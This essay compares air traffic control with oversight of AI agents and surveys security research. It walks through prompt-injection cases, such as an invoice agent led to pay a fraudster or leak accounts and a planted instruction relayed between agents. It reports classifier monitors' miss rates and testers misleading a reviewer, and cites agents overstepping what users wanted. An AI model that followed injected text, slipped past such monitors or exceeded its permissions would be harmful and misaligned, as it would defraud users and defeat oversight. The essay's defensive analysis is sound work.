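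A controller can also work out from an aircraft's course roughly where it will be in a minute, but an invoice has no course from which to predict its next change. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model may spend seconds or minutes reasoning about what it has read, while a tool call takes milliseconds. Other agents can change the record several times before the first agent acts on it.

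The most important difference is that an agent carries information from one area into the next, whereas an aircraft that descends from class A into class G takes nothing from class A with it. An agent that reads the accounts and then opens the mailbox still has the accounts in its context (the text the model works from), and anything there can end up in the next message.

### Two agents and one record

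The airspace comparison works best for conflicts between plans that are each sound on their own. Databases have handled such conflicts for decades. Suppose the supplier that sent the £8,400 invoice then sends a credit note for £400 and a delivery charge of £150, and two agents enter them at about the same time.

| Time | Agent A: credit note | Agent B: delivery charge | Amount on record |
|---|---|---|---|
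| 10.02.00 | Reads £8,400 | | £8,400 |
| 10.02.05 | | Reads £8,400 | £8,400 |
| 10.02.40 | Writes £8,000 | | £8,000 |
| 10.02.55 | | Writes £8,550 | £8,550 |

The invoice should come to £8,150. Agent B has overwritten agent A's change without having read it, and the company will pay £400 too much. Database engineers call this a lost update.

Locking prevents this. Agent A locks the invoice before reading it, so agent B waits until 10.02.40, when it reads £8,000 and writes £8,150. A lock is much like a clearance, because the agent asks first and others stay out until it has finished.

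Under optimistic concurrency control, both agents read version 7 of the record and start work without asking permission. The database accepts agent A's change and saves it as version 8. When agent B tries to save a change based on version 7, the database rejects it, and agent B has to read the invoice again and redo the sum. An advisory service also lets everyone proceed without permission, but it can't refuse anything at the end.

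Agents do need some protection of this kind. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a small test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry without it, and silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials.

Both methods suit agents badly, because an agent may hold a lock for minutes where an ordinary program would hold it for milliseconds. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *CoAgent* on ten sets of tasks in which agents interfered with each other. With locking, agents often waited for records held by other waiting agents, and the work went only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time. With optimistic control, agents had to start again so often that the work took longer than running them one at a time, and model usage cost 1.83 times as much. With no control at all, only 13% of trials gave correct results.

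Some systems drop the later agent's operation instead of making it wait. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found that this form of locking removed every instance of the measured anomaly in tests with GPT-4o. Here, dropping the later operation would lose the delivery charge instead of the credit note.

Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, is closer to a real advisory service. It notifies an agent when another has changed something it read, and the agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps. Agents worked 1.4 times as fast as when they ran one at a time, with correctness within 5% of that baseline. But CoAgent relies on the agent's judgement, and in 5% of trials a cheap model misjudged whether a notice was relevant. CoAgent also needs a way to undo every change, so it would be poorly suited to bank payments.

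None of this helps against fraud, and neither do shared plans. An agent that follows the fraudster's instruction can lock the invoice, pay the wrong account and release the lock, while leaving the database's records consistent.

### Three permitted steps

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent read its confidential accounts to check earlier payments. The agent also reads email from outside, because invoices arrive that way, and may write back to suppliers about missing order numbers. A supplier then emails to offer an early-payment discount if the company replies with a list of last quarter's payments to all its suppliers. The agent is allowed both to look up payments and to reply to suppliers, so it sends the list, and the supplier learns what its competitors charge.

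A rule that checks each tool call on its own, as Progent's rules do, can limit who receives the reply, but it can't detect that the reply's text came from the accounts. *AGATE* (2026) calls this a compositional attack, in which each operation can be legitimate but the combination is harmful.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an agent can leak data when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors fixed most of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But users who connect tools from different vendors can recreate the combination themselves, and Willison advises them to avoid it altogether.

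The company could follow this advice by removing the agent's permission to reply, but it would lose a useful function. The agent might also still leak data, since Willison notes that an agent can do so just by loading an image from a web address.

Stricter classes would not solve the problem, because leaks do not always cross a boundary between systems. Web browsers have a boundary rule, the same-origin policy, which limits how code from one website can interact with another website's resources. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that restoring this rule for agents that use browsers is neither sufficient nor necessary. An agent can leak private account details without leaving a site, by posting them in a public comment. Legitimate tasks also often require crossing sites, for example to collect laptop specifications from several shops in one table.

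### The confused deputy

An older proposal, best known from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, changes what a permission consists of. The paper describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers using its compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, could name a file to receive debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named that file for the notes, the compiler overwrote the billing data.

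The compiler had used its own authority to write to a file the customer named. Hardy calls it a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for which file. The engineers could have made the compiler reject that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some customers might have good reason to write there. They added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, then found applications that needed more than two.

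Hardy's solution is a capability, which both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging notes. A customer who knew only the name of the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents, and the invoice agent shows why. It acts with the company's authority but takes details from strangers' documents. If it holds a general bank credential, it can pay any account number a fraudster supplies. The accounts department could instead give it a capability to pay only this supplier's registered account, much like the single-payment credential in the Cleared class. The agent could not use that capability to pay the account in the fraudster's email.

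In *Governing AI With Power, Not Metaphors*, Conway describes a current form of capability, a signed token that travels with the request and grants one user's authority, within a stated scope, for 60 seconds. Conway thinks companies waste effort on registering agents and should instead govern each use of a capability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends capabilities, but adds that a policy should control what data passes between tools.

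The leak of the accounts shows why that addition matters. The agent properly holds one capability to read the accounts and another to write to the supplier, but neither restricts what information from the accounts it may send to the supplier.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along whenever software copies or combines it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system for agents built on this principle. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted, and anything derived from two pieces of data may go only to readers on both lists.

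For the reply to the supplier, the readers work out as follows, where ∩ means "on both lists":

```
readers(accounts) = {finance, auditor}
readers(email)    = {finance, supplier}
readers(reply)    = {finance, auditor} ∩ {finance, supplier}
                  = {finance}
```

Before the agent sends the reply, FIDES compares the recipient with the list. The supplier is not on it, so FIDES blocks the message. The check does not depend on the wording, so disguising the figures or translating them into French makes no difference.

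This rule limits what an injected instruction can achieve, but it doesn't stop the agent from following the instruction. A separate rule allows an action such as a payment only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision to take it or its details.

That is awkward for an agent whose job is to read outside email. Once an untrusted email enters its context, everything the model does afterwards counts as untrusted, so the agent can't pay anyone. FIDES therefore hides the email behind a placeholder, which the agent can pass to a tool without reading the email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and answers questions about it. If the answer can only be yes or no, a policy may let the agent act on it, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. A wrong answer can still lose money if the question was whether to pay.

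### How CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes the whole plan as a short program. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. Whenever the plan needs something from an email, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. A simplified plan for the invoice might look like this:

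```
email   = read_latest_invoice()
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the number, amount and account", email)
order   = find_order(invoice.number)
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The fraudster's hidden instruction to skip a check now reaches only the quarantined model, which can't remove a line from the program. But that model can still report the fraudster's account number, and the program's last line would then send the payment there. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses a similar invoice to show that a fixed sequence of steps doesn't protect the data that passes through it.

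CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies a policy before each tool call. The company's policy could require every payee's account number to come from the supplier register. In this plan the number comes from an email, so the interpreter would refuse the payment. A better plan would look up the number in the register.

CaMeL also gives the company some control over purpose. Its labels cover only sources and readers, but the plan comes from the user's request alone. A request to pay an invoice should produce a program with no line that sends the accounts to anybody, and an email can't add one. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about the whole task, such as requiring an approval before a payment on every path through the program. If a plan fails, the checker returns the path that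 broke the rule so that the model can rewrite the plan.

The protection can disappear when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each running CaMeL. An orchestrator got job applicants' details from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator handled it as data. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent, which treated the entire request as its user's instructions and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and passing the labels along with the data.

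### What the tests found

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never when the agents also kept instructions and data apart.

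The averages combine very different results for individual models. With no defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the zero, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in large-scale tests.

Zverev and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker, who dictates a model's output as soon as the model receives untrusted text. Between 53% and 73% of attacks succeeded against a place-based defence built on the same-origin policy, depending on the model. None succeeded against their own system, SPIDES, which tracks labels on individual parts of a web page. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for the place-based defence, which needed fewer because it checked less.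 The test also assumed that the user never approved an unsafe request.

The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. When Girrens and Wang switched on label checks in their own system, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many legitimate tasks require acting on outside information, as when a new supplier's account number appears only on its invoice. On a benchmark of multi-step professional work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

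Agents that operate a screen have a harder time, because they have to plan before they see what is on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an agent that plans for every screen it might encounter and retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add steps to the plan but may still trick the agent into taking a harmful branch already in it.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that completion rates alone make these systems look worse than they are. They also counted human approvals, because an agent without labels needs a person to approve its consequential actions to be equally safe. The table gives their AgentDojo results with o3-mini, an older reasoning model.

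| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels, asks only when an action breaks a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | About 17 | 59.1% |

Kolluri and colleagues designed Prudentia themselves. Even the plain labels cut approvals by a third without reducing the number of completed tasks, which is a good argument against asking a person to approve every consequential action.

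### Somebody still has to write the policy

One objection is that all these systems enforce decisions that people have to make. Somebody must decide that only finance and the auditor may read the accounts, and that the supplier register can be trusted. SPIDES relies on website owners to label the parts of their pages, and on users to list the owners they trust. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's and Progent's guarantees are only as good as the policies people write. If somebody mislabels the accounts as public, the software will keep that label and let the supplier receive them.

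Labels also accumulate, which security researchers call label creep. Suppose the agent reads the accounts in the morning, and in the afternoon a supplier asks when it will be paid. The answer, "Friday", comes from the accounts, so it carries their label and only finance may read it.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how sensitive labels spread through groups of agents, without running any language models. The labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. The company could therefore give the accounts to a separate agent that never writes to suppliers. But no arrangement prevented the spread entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a way to remove labels, known as declassification.

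The reply "Friday" is probably safe to release, but "Friday, if the bank extends our loan" is not, even though both come from the same accounts. Kolluri and colleagues let a user vouch for an untrusted document once, so that an agent can work through a ten-item to-do list without ten approvals. They deliberately offer no such one-time approval for confidential data, because whether to release it depends too much on the situation. A person has to approve each message that contains confidential data, so the hardest cases still require clearance.

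SPIDES's rules also depend partly on place. It applies its stricter rule to clicks on trusted sites, where the user may have an account and a click could spend money. The rule is looser on other sites, where a click can at worst leak data.

Labels can't replace conflict checks either. The two payments for the same invoice at 10.02 would have carried the same labels, so any policy that allowed one would have allowed the other.

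## Can whoever grants clearance keep up?

Most of the positions leave some decisions to an approver. Raj's slow path, the Cleared class for payments and the release of confidential data all make an agent wait for a yes or no. The positions differ on how many requests there should be, and the right number depends partly on how many an approver can judge well.

### How aviation limits a controller's work

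Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that sectors range from a few cubic miles near the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude. A large sector has room for far more aircraft than one person can follow, so its capacity depends mainly on the controller's workload.

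The FAA gives each en-route sector a monitor alert parameter, expressed as a number of aircraft in the sector at once. The traditional formula allows about 36 seconds of a controller's time per aircraft. If flights take nine minutes on average to cross a sector, the number is 15. The formula caps it at 18, though managers can adjust it for local conditions.

The number triggers a warning and is not a hard limit. When software forecasts that traffic in a sector will exceed it, traffic managers can split the sector between two controllers, space arrivals further apart, reroute flights, or hold departures on the ground. They act before the aircraft arrive, so the controller does not have to deal with the excess alone. A company could set a similar number for whoever approves its agents' payments, and delay new tasks when forecast requests exceed it.

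### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Both were in class B airspace, where controllers separate all aircraft.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, named workload as one of several causes. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, though the tower could have split the two jobs between two people. The board found that the combined workload had reduced the tower team's awareness of the traffic.

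The controller had also handed the task of keeping the two aircraft apart to the helicopter's crew, who had reported seeing the jet and asked to avoid it themselves. This practice, called visual separation, saves controllers work, but the crew may have been looking at a different aircraft. The board criticised the air traffic system for relying on visual separation too heavily to keep traffic moving.

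The remaining problem was that the FAA had placed a helicopter route so close to one runway's approach path that a helicopter at the maximum permitted height could pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. A less busy controller might have noticed the danger sooner, but could not have changed the route that evening. According to Scientific American, warnings appeared on the tower's screens at least 20 seconds before the collision.

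An overloaded approver can make the same compromise as the controller by asking an agent whether it has checked the account number and accepting the answer. A company can repeat the FAA's mistake by sending the same invoices to two agents and relying on an approver to notice every duplicate.

### Thirty seconds per request

Suppose one person approves agents' requests and spends an average of 30 seconds on each, enough to compare an account number with a register. That person can handle 120 requests an hour. The standard model of a single queue assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. It gives a simple formula for the average time between a request and its answer, in hours:

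```
average time = 1 / (requests the approver can handle per hour
                    - requests arriving per hour)
```

| Requests per hour | Share of time the approver is busy | Average time to an answer | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 1 |
| 100 | 83% | 3 minutes | 5 |
| 115 | 96% | 12 minutes | 23 |
| 119 | 99% | 1 hour | 119 |

Going from 100 to 115 requests an hour quadruples the average time. Above 120, the queue keeps growing.

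If a second approver shares the queue at 115 requests an hour, the average time falls sharply, to about 39 seconds. But the two approvers also need to share what they know, or each could approve one of the two payments for the duplicate invoice.

The company could reduce the number of requests instead. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes running Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can edit files in its workspace but has no network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%. The same cut would reduce 115 requests an hour to about 18, and the average time from 12 minutes to 35 seconds. However, a sandbox mostly removes the easy requests. If the rest took two minutes each to judge, the average time would be about five minutes.

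*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Under the manual system, a person would have had to approve each of the other 720, which would take six hours at 30 seconds per action. A second program reviewed them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

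The ratio may differ for other kinds of agent. A programming agent spends much of its time on files that somebody can restore, while the invoice agent's job is to send money. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents as irreversible. If only those needed approval, one person could in principle cover agents making 15,000 calls an hour. But software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and Claude classified each call in isolation, so a step that was harmless alone but part of a harmful sequence could have counted as reversible.

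### How well people check

The calculation assumes that the approver reads each request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect approver would accept 99.9% of requests if 999 in 1,000 were harmless.

By comparison, the company found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. This suggests that people examine a plan more carefully than a single command, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they think it is dangerous.

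A better test is to show people requests known to be harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

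The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 30 seconds a prompt, an approver would reach the fiftieth in 25 minutes. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

The study probably understates what a careful professional could do. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas a clerk who has to answer for a wrong payment may read more closely. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and its announcement omits how many harmless commands the testers refused.

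Evidence from real sessions points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But a model graded the harm, and because users had chosen their own settings, the difference may partly reflect who used each setting and for what.

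Many users skip manual approval entirely. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. On the platform that customers use to build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex.

By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic considers nearly all of these rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had approved every command beginning with "python".

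Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. They list time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight, and an approver with 23 requests in the queue is short of time.

### When the approver is a program

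The obvious answer is to have a program do the approving, since programs don't get tired. Claude Code does this with a classifier that runs a language model in two stages. The first stage quickly decides whether to allow or block a request, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the request, the second stage reasons through the same request before deciding. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous action, and it leaves out the results of tool calls because they may contain injected instructions.

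The company tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions. The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% but missed 17%. Because there were only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

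When harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of wrongful refusals can make most refusals wrong. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and an approver catches 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only 80 of its 1,079 refusals, or about 7%, are correct. The table also assumes that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, but uses Anthropic's measured error rates.

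| Approver | Harmful requests missed, out of 100 | Harmless requests refused, out of 99,900 | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly refuses 1% | 20 | 999 | 7% |
| Claude Code's quick stage alone | 7 | About 8,500 | 1% |
| Both stages | 17 | About 400 | 17% |

The second stage prevents about 8,100 wrongful refusals but lets ten more harmful requests through. That may be sensible for programming. For bank payments, a company might prefer the stricter setting, but a person reviewing its refusals would find about 90 false alarms for every real one and could soon start overriding the refusals.

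In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a user who says "Pay the supplier" has not clearly agreed to a payment into a new bank account.

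The classifier missed fewer harmful actions when it had more context. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked it with synthetic harmful actions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. A separate test of prompt injection is weaker evidence about the classifier, because attacks rarely succeeded even without it. None of the 720 attacks on each of three recent Claude models succeeded with the classifier on, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded with no extra safeguards.

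OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of the overreaching actions in a synthetic test, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a security guarantee, because testers misled it into approving commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that Anthropic's classifier had a miss rate of 81% in a stress test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests.

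These programs can answer far more requests than a person can, but they check whether an action fits one user's wishes. Like Progent's rules, they don't account for what a second agent is about to do, so they could approve both payments for the duplicate invoice. Preventing that is closer to an air traffic controller's job, which researchers have also tried to automate.

### AI as an air traffic controller

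*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assessed two programs against criteria for human trainees on the first course at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that keep aircraft apart. Neither is a language model. Each program controlled three half-hour simulations while an instructor watched, and a certified assessor then graded it on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors.

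In January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas, and Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination. Hawk's developers then revised it, and in August it passed in every area except safety.

Hawk failed on safety even though the assessor noted that it had kept aircraft separated throughout. NATS teaches trainees to issue clearances that will remain safe even if the controller gives no further instructions. If an aircraft needs to climb through another's path, for instance, the trainee can clear it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and let it continue climbing once the two have passed. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation without relying on further instructions, and one unsafe clearance.

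An approver of AI agents could adopt the same standard and grant only permissions that remain safe if the approver is called away, such as a credential that works for one payment and expires in ten minutes. Permission to start a batch of payments while the approver watches for mistakes would not meet this standard, because its safety depends on the approver staying.

Three half-hour runs in a fictional sector are a small test, and Carvell and colleagues excluded radio communication and human factors. Working controllers have since watched both programs in simulation and frequently judged them to fall short of good controlling, according to *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026). They thought Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots. Falcon displayed its plans for all the relevant flights,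 which one controller called "a lot to interpret". A person who supervises a machine approver may also have a lot to interpret, because they would be reading explanations instead of requests.

Language models reply quickly enough to be controllers, but often give the wrong instruction. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the pilot's side of 36 radio exchanges from a flight around San Francisco Bay. The models' median reply times ranged from 0.26 to 1.74 seconds. At the slowest median, one copy could answer about 2,000 requests an hour. Another language model scored the replies at about 4.1 out of 5 for using callsigns correctly but 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who re-scored 180 replies gave scores about a point higher, but also rated operational correctness lowest.

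Adding more rules to the models' instructions did not help, and the longest set made the replies much worse. Some models answered "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, then repeated the mistake because their earlier answers were part of the conversation. The test covered a single flight, and stronger models have since come out. The models also had no radar picture or live weather, so better reasoning alone might not have been enough. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current models out of the control loop and using them to draft routine messages or help with training.

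*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, an agent that would simulate each clearance before issuing it. Every few seconds, Mallard would project the traffic up to an hour ahead and check whether aircraft would stay apart in different winds, with pilots who respond slowly, or after 15 minutes without radio contact. So far it has had only preliminary tests in simplified scenarios.

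Mallard's task is manageable partly because its aircraft follow fixed lanes, so it chooses from a short list of manoeuvres instead of every possible heading. Payments can have a similar structure, since the program in the Cleared class only has to compare a few details with existing records. Such a check is much harder to build for an email, which might say anything.

### Agents can usually wait

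An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and circling burns fuel, so traffic managers would rather hold it on the ground. An agent can often wait hours before making a payment with little harm, so a long queue need not lead to an accident. Wrongful refusals usually do little harm as well. Anthropic says that Claude typically needs a single retry after one. Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it receives.

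Agents also stop on their own. Claude Code pauses with a question for the user more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, and on hard tasks it pauses this way more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

Delays add up when a task needs many approvals. Twenty consecutive approvals take an hour at three minutes each and four hours at twelve. An agent that locks a record while it waits also holds up everyone else who needs it. Some tasks can't wait at all, such as blocking an intruder who is already inside a network.

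An approval can also go out of date, since the supplier may cancel the invoice while the agent waits. The approval should apply only to the version of the invoice the approver saw.

Asking for approval before the agent starts would avoid some of this. One decision could cover a whole plan, as a flight's first clearance often covers the route to its destination, and the agent would hold no locks while it waited. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but Anthropic's study did not test whether they notice a dangerous step hidden in one. An agent that learns what to do as it works would also still need amendments to its approved plan. Drone operators reduce the load by letting software compare their flight plans, so that a controller need not approve each one.

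The bigger difficulty is that people dislike waiting. Pausing an agent keeps it safe only while its user leaves the checks on, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

### What to measure

A company could test whether an approver can keep up by planting harmful requests in a real approval queue, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the approver lets through at different workloads. Airport security already uses a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags to check that screeners notice them.

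The company would randomly assign approvers to different loads, perhaps 20, 60 and 100 requests an hour, so that those who click quickly did not all end up in the busiest group. It would compare people, a program, and a program that refers doubtful cases to people. It would need to record the share of harmful requests caught, wrongful refusals, waiting times and how many users turned the checks off. Some of the planted requests should be pairs that are harmful only together, such as two payments for the same invoice, because the published tests of Claude Code and Codex assess one agent's actions at a time.

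Such an experiment would be slow if it kept harmful requests as rare as they are in practice. If 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, a person who handles 100 requests an hour would see about four harmful ones in a 40-hour week. Estimating the catch rate to within ten percentage points could take around 100 harmful requests, or 25 weeks of one person's work. Planting them more often would be quicker, but approvers might start to expect them.

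If people still caught most of the harmful requests at 100 an hour, the argument that human approval cannot scale would be much weaker. If only the program caught most of them at that rate, companies could keep advance clearance and have people handle only the exceptions. If every kind of approver caught a smaller share as the load rose, companies would be left with aviation's older remedy and have to limit requests, as controllers limit the flights entering a sector.

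## Who has authority when an agent crosses many systems?

Even an approver with no queue of requests can grant only the permissions they control. The company's approver can let the invoice agent order a payment of £8,400, but can't make the bank accept the order or stop the supplier from changing the invoice in the meantime. Each system on the agent's route has an owner who sets its rules, but no owner has authority over the whole route.

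Similarly, no single controller has authority over a long flight from take-off to landing. The flight stays safe because controllers know which aircraft are coming, when they become responsible for them, and what rules everyone else is following.

### How controllers hand over a flight

Only one unit at a time controls a given volume of airspace. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that set up ICAO, recognises each country's sovereignty over the air above its territory. A country can let a neighbour control part of that air without giving up sovereignty. Over the high seas, where no country is sovereign, governments agree region by region which of them will provide air traffic services.

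Neighbouring units set out the procedure for routine handovers in a letter of agreement. It typically fixes the points and heights at which flights cross the boundary, how far apart they must be when they cross, and when the receiving controller may start to turn or climb them. Controllers can then hand over hundreds of flights a day without negotiating each one.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, records how control of a Russian Tupolev airliner passed between centres as it flew from Moscow to Barcelona on 1 July 2002. Munich took over from Vienna at 21.15 UTC. The controller at Zurich, the next centre, had the flight's details on a control strip in good time, through an advance exchange that controllers call coordination. At 21.29.54 Munich told the crew to change to Zurich's radio frequency, and 17 seconds later they called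 Zurich. By 21.31.00 a new transponder code on Munich's radar showed that Zurich had accepted control.

When a flight passes from one air traffic control unit to another, control transfers at a point the two units have agreed, which may come after the crew changes frequency. Until then, the crew is talking to a controller who can't change the flight's course without asking the previous one.

Handovers also depend on common rules, so that a clearance means the same thing on both sides of a border. But Russia had published its own rule for aircraft converging at the same height, under which one pilot descends and the other climbs. Under ICAO's rule, the pilot who has the other aircraft on the right gives way. Germany's rule matched ICAO's, and it applied to the Russian crew while they were flying over Germany.

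An AI agent gets little of this. It logs in to the supplier's portal with valid credentials, but the supplier has had no notice of the visit or its purpose. Handovers go wrong even inside one company. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot passes on a contractor's travel request in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form, which would serve the same purpose as a control strip, the empty "departure airport" field would have stopped the booking.

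### Two instructions over Überlingen

The Tupolev collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany four and a half minutes after Zurich accepted it, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. A letter of agreement made Zurich responsible for that German airspace, so one controller had undisputed authority over both aircraft. He was working alone at two screens, on two radio frequencies, and noticed too late that both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths.

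Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks other aircraft by their transponders and works without ground equipment. When a collision is close, it gives the crew a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The devices on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other gets "descend".

| Time (UTC) | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
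|---|---|---|---|
| 21.34.49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | Crew begins to descend within seconds | Level at 36,000 feet |
| 21.34.56 | Finishes the instruction | TCAS advises a climb, but the crew keeps descending | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew descends |
| 21.35.03 | Repeats the instruction | Crew descends faster | Descending |
| 21.35.19 | Does not hear the Boeing's call | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
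| 21.35.32 | | Collision | Collision |

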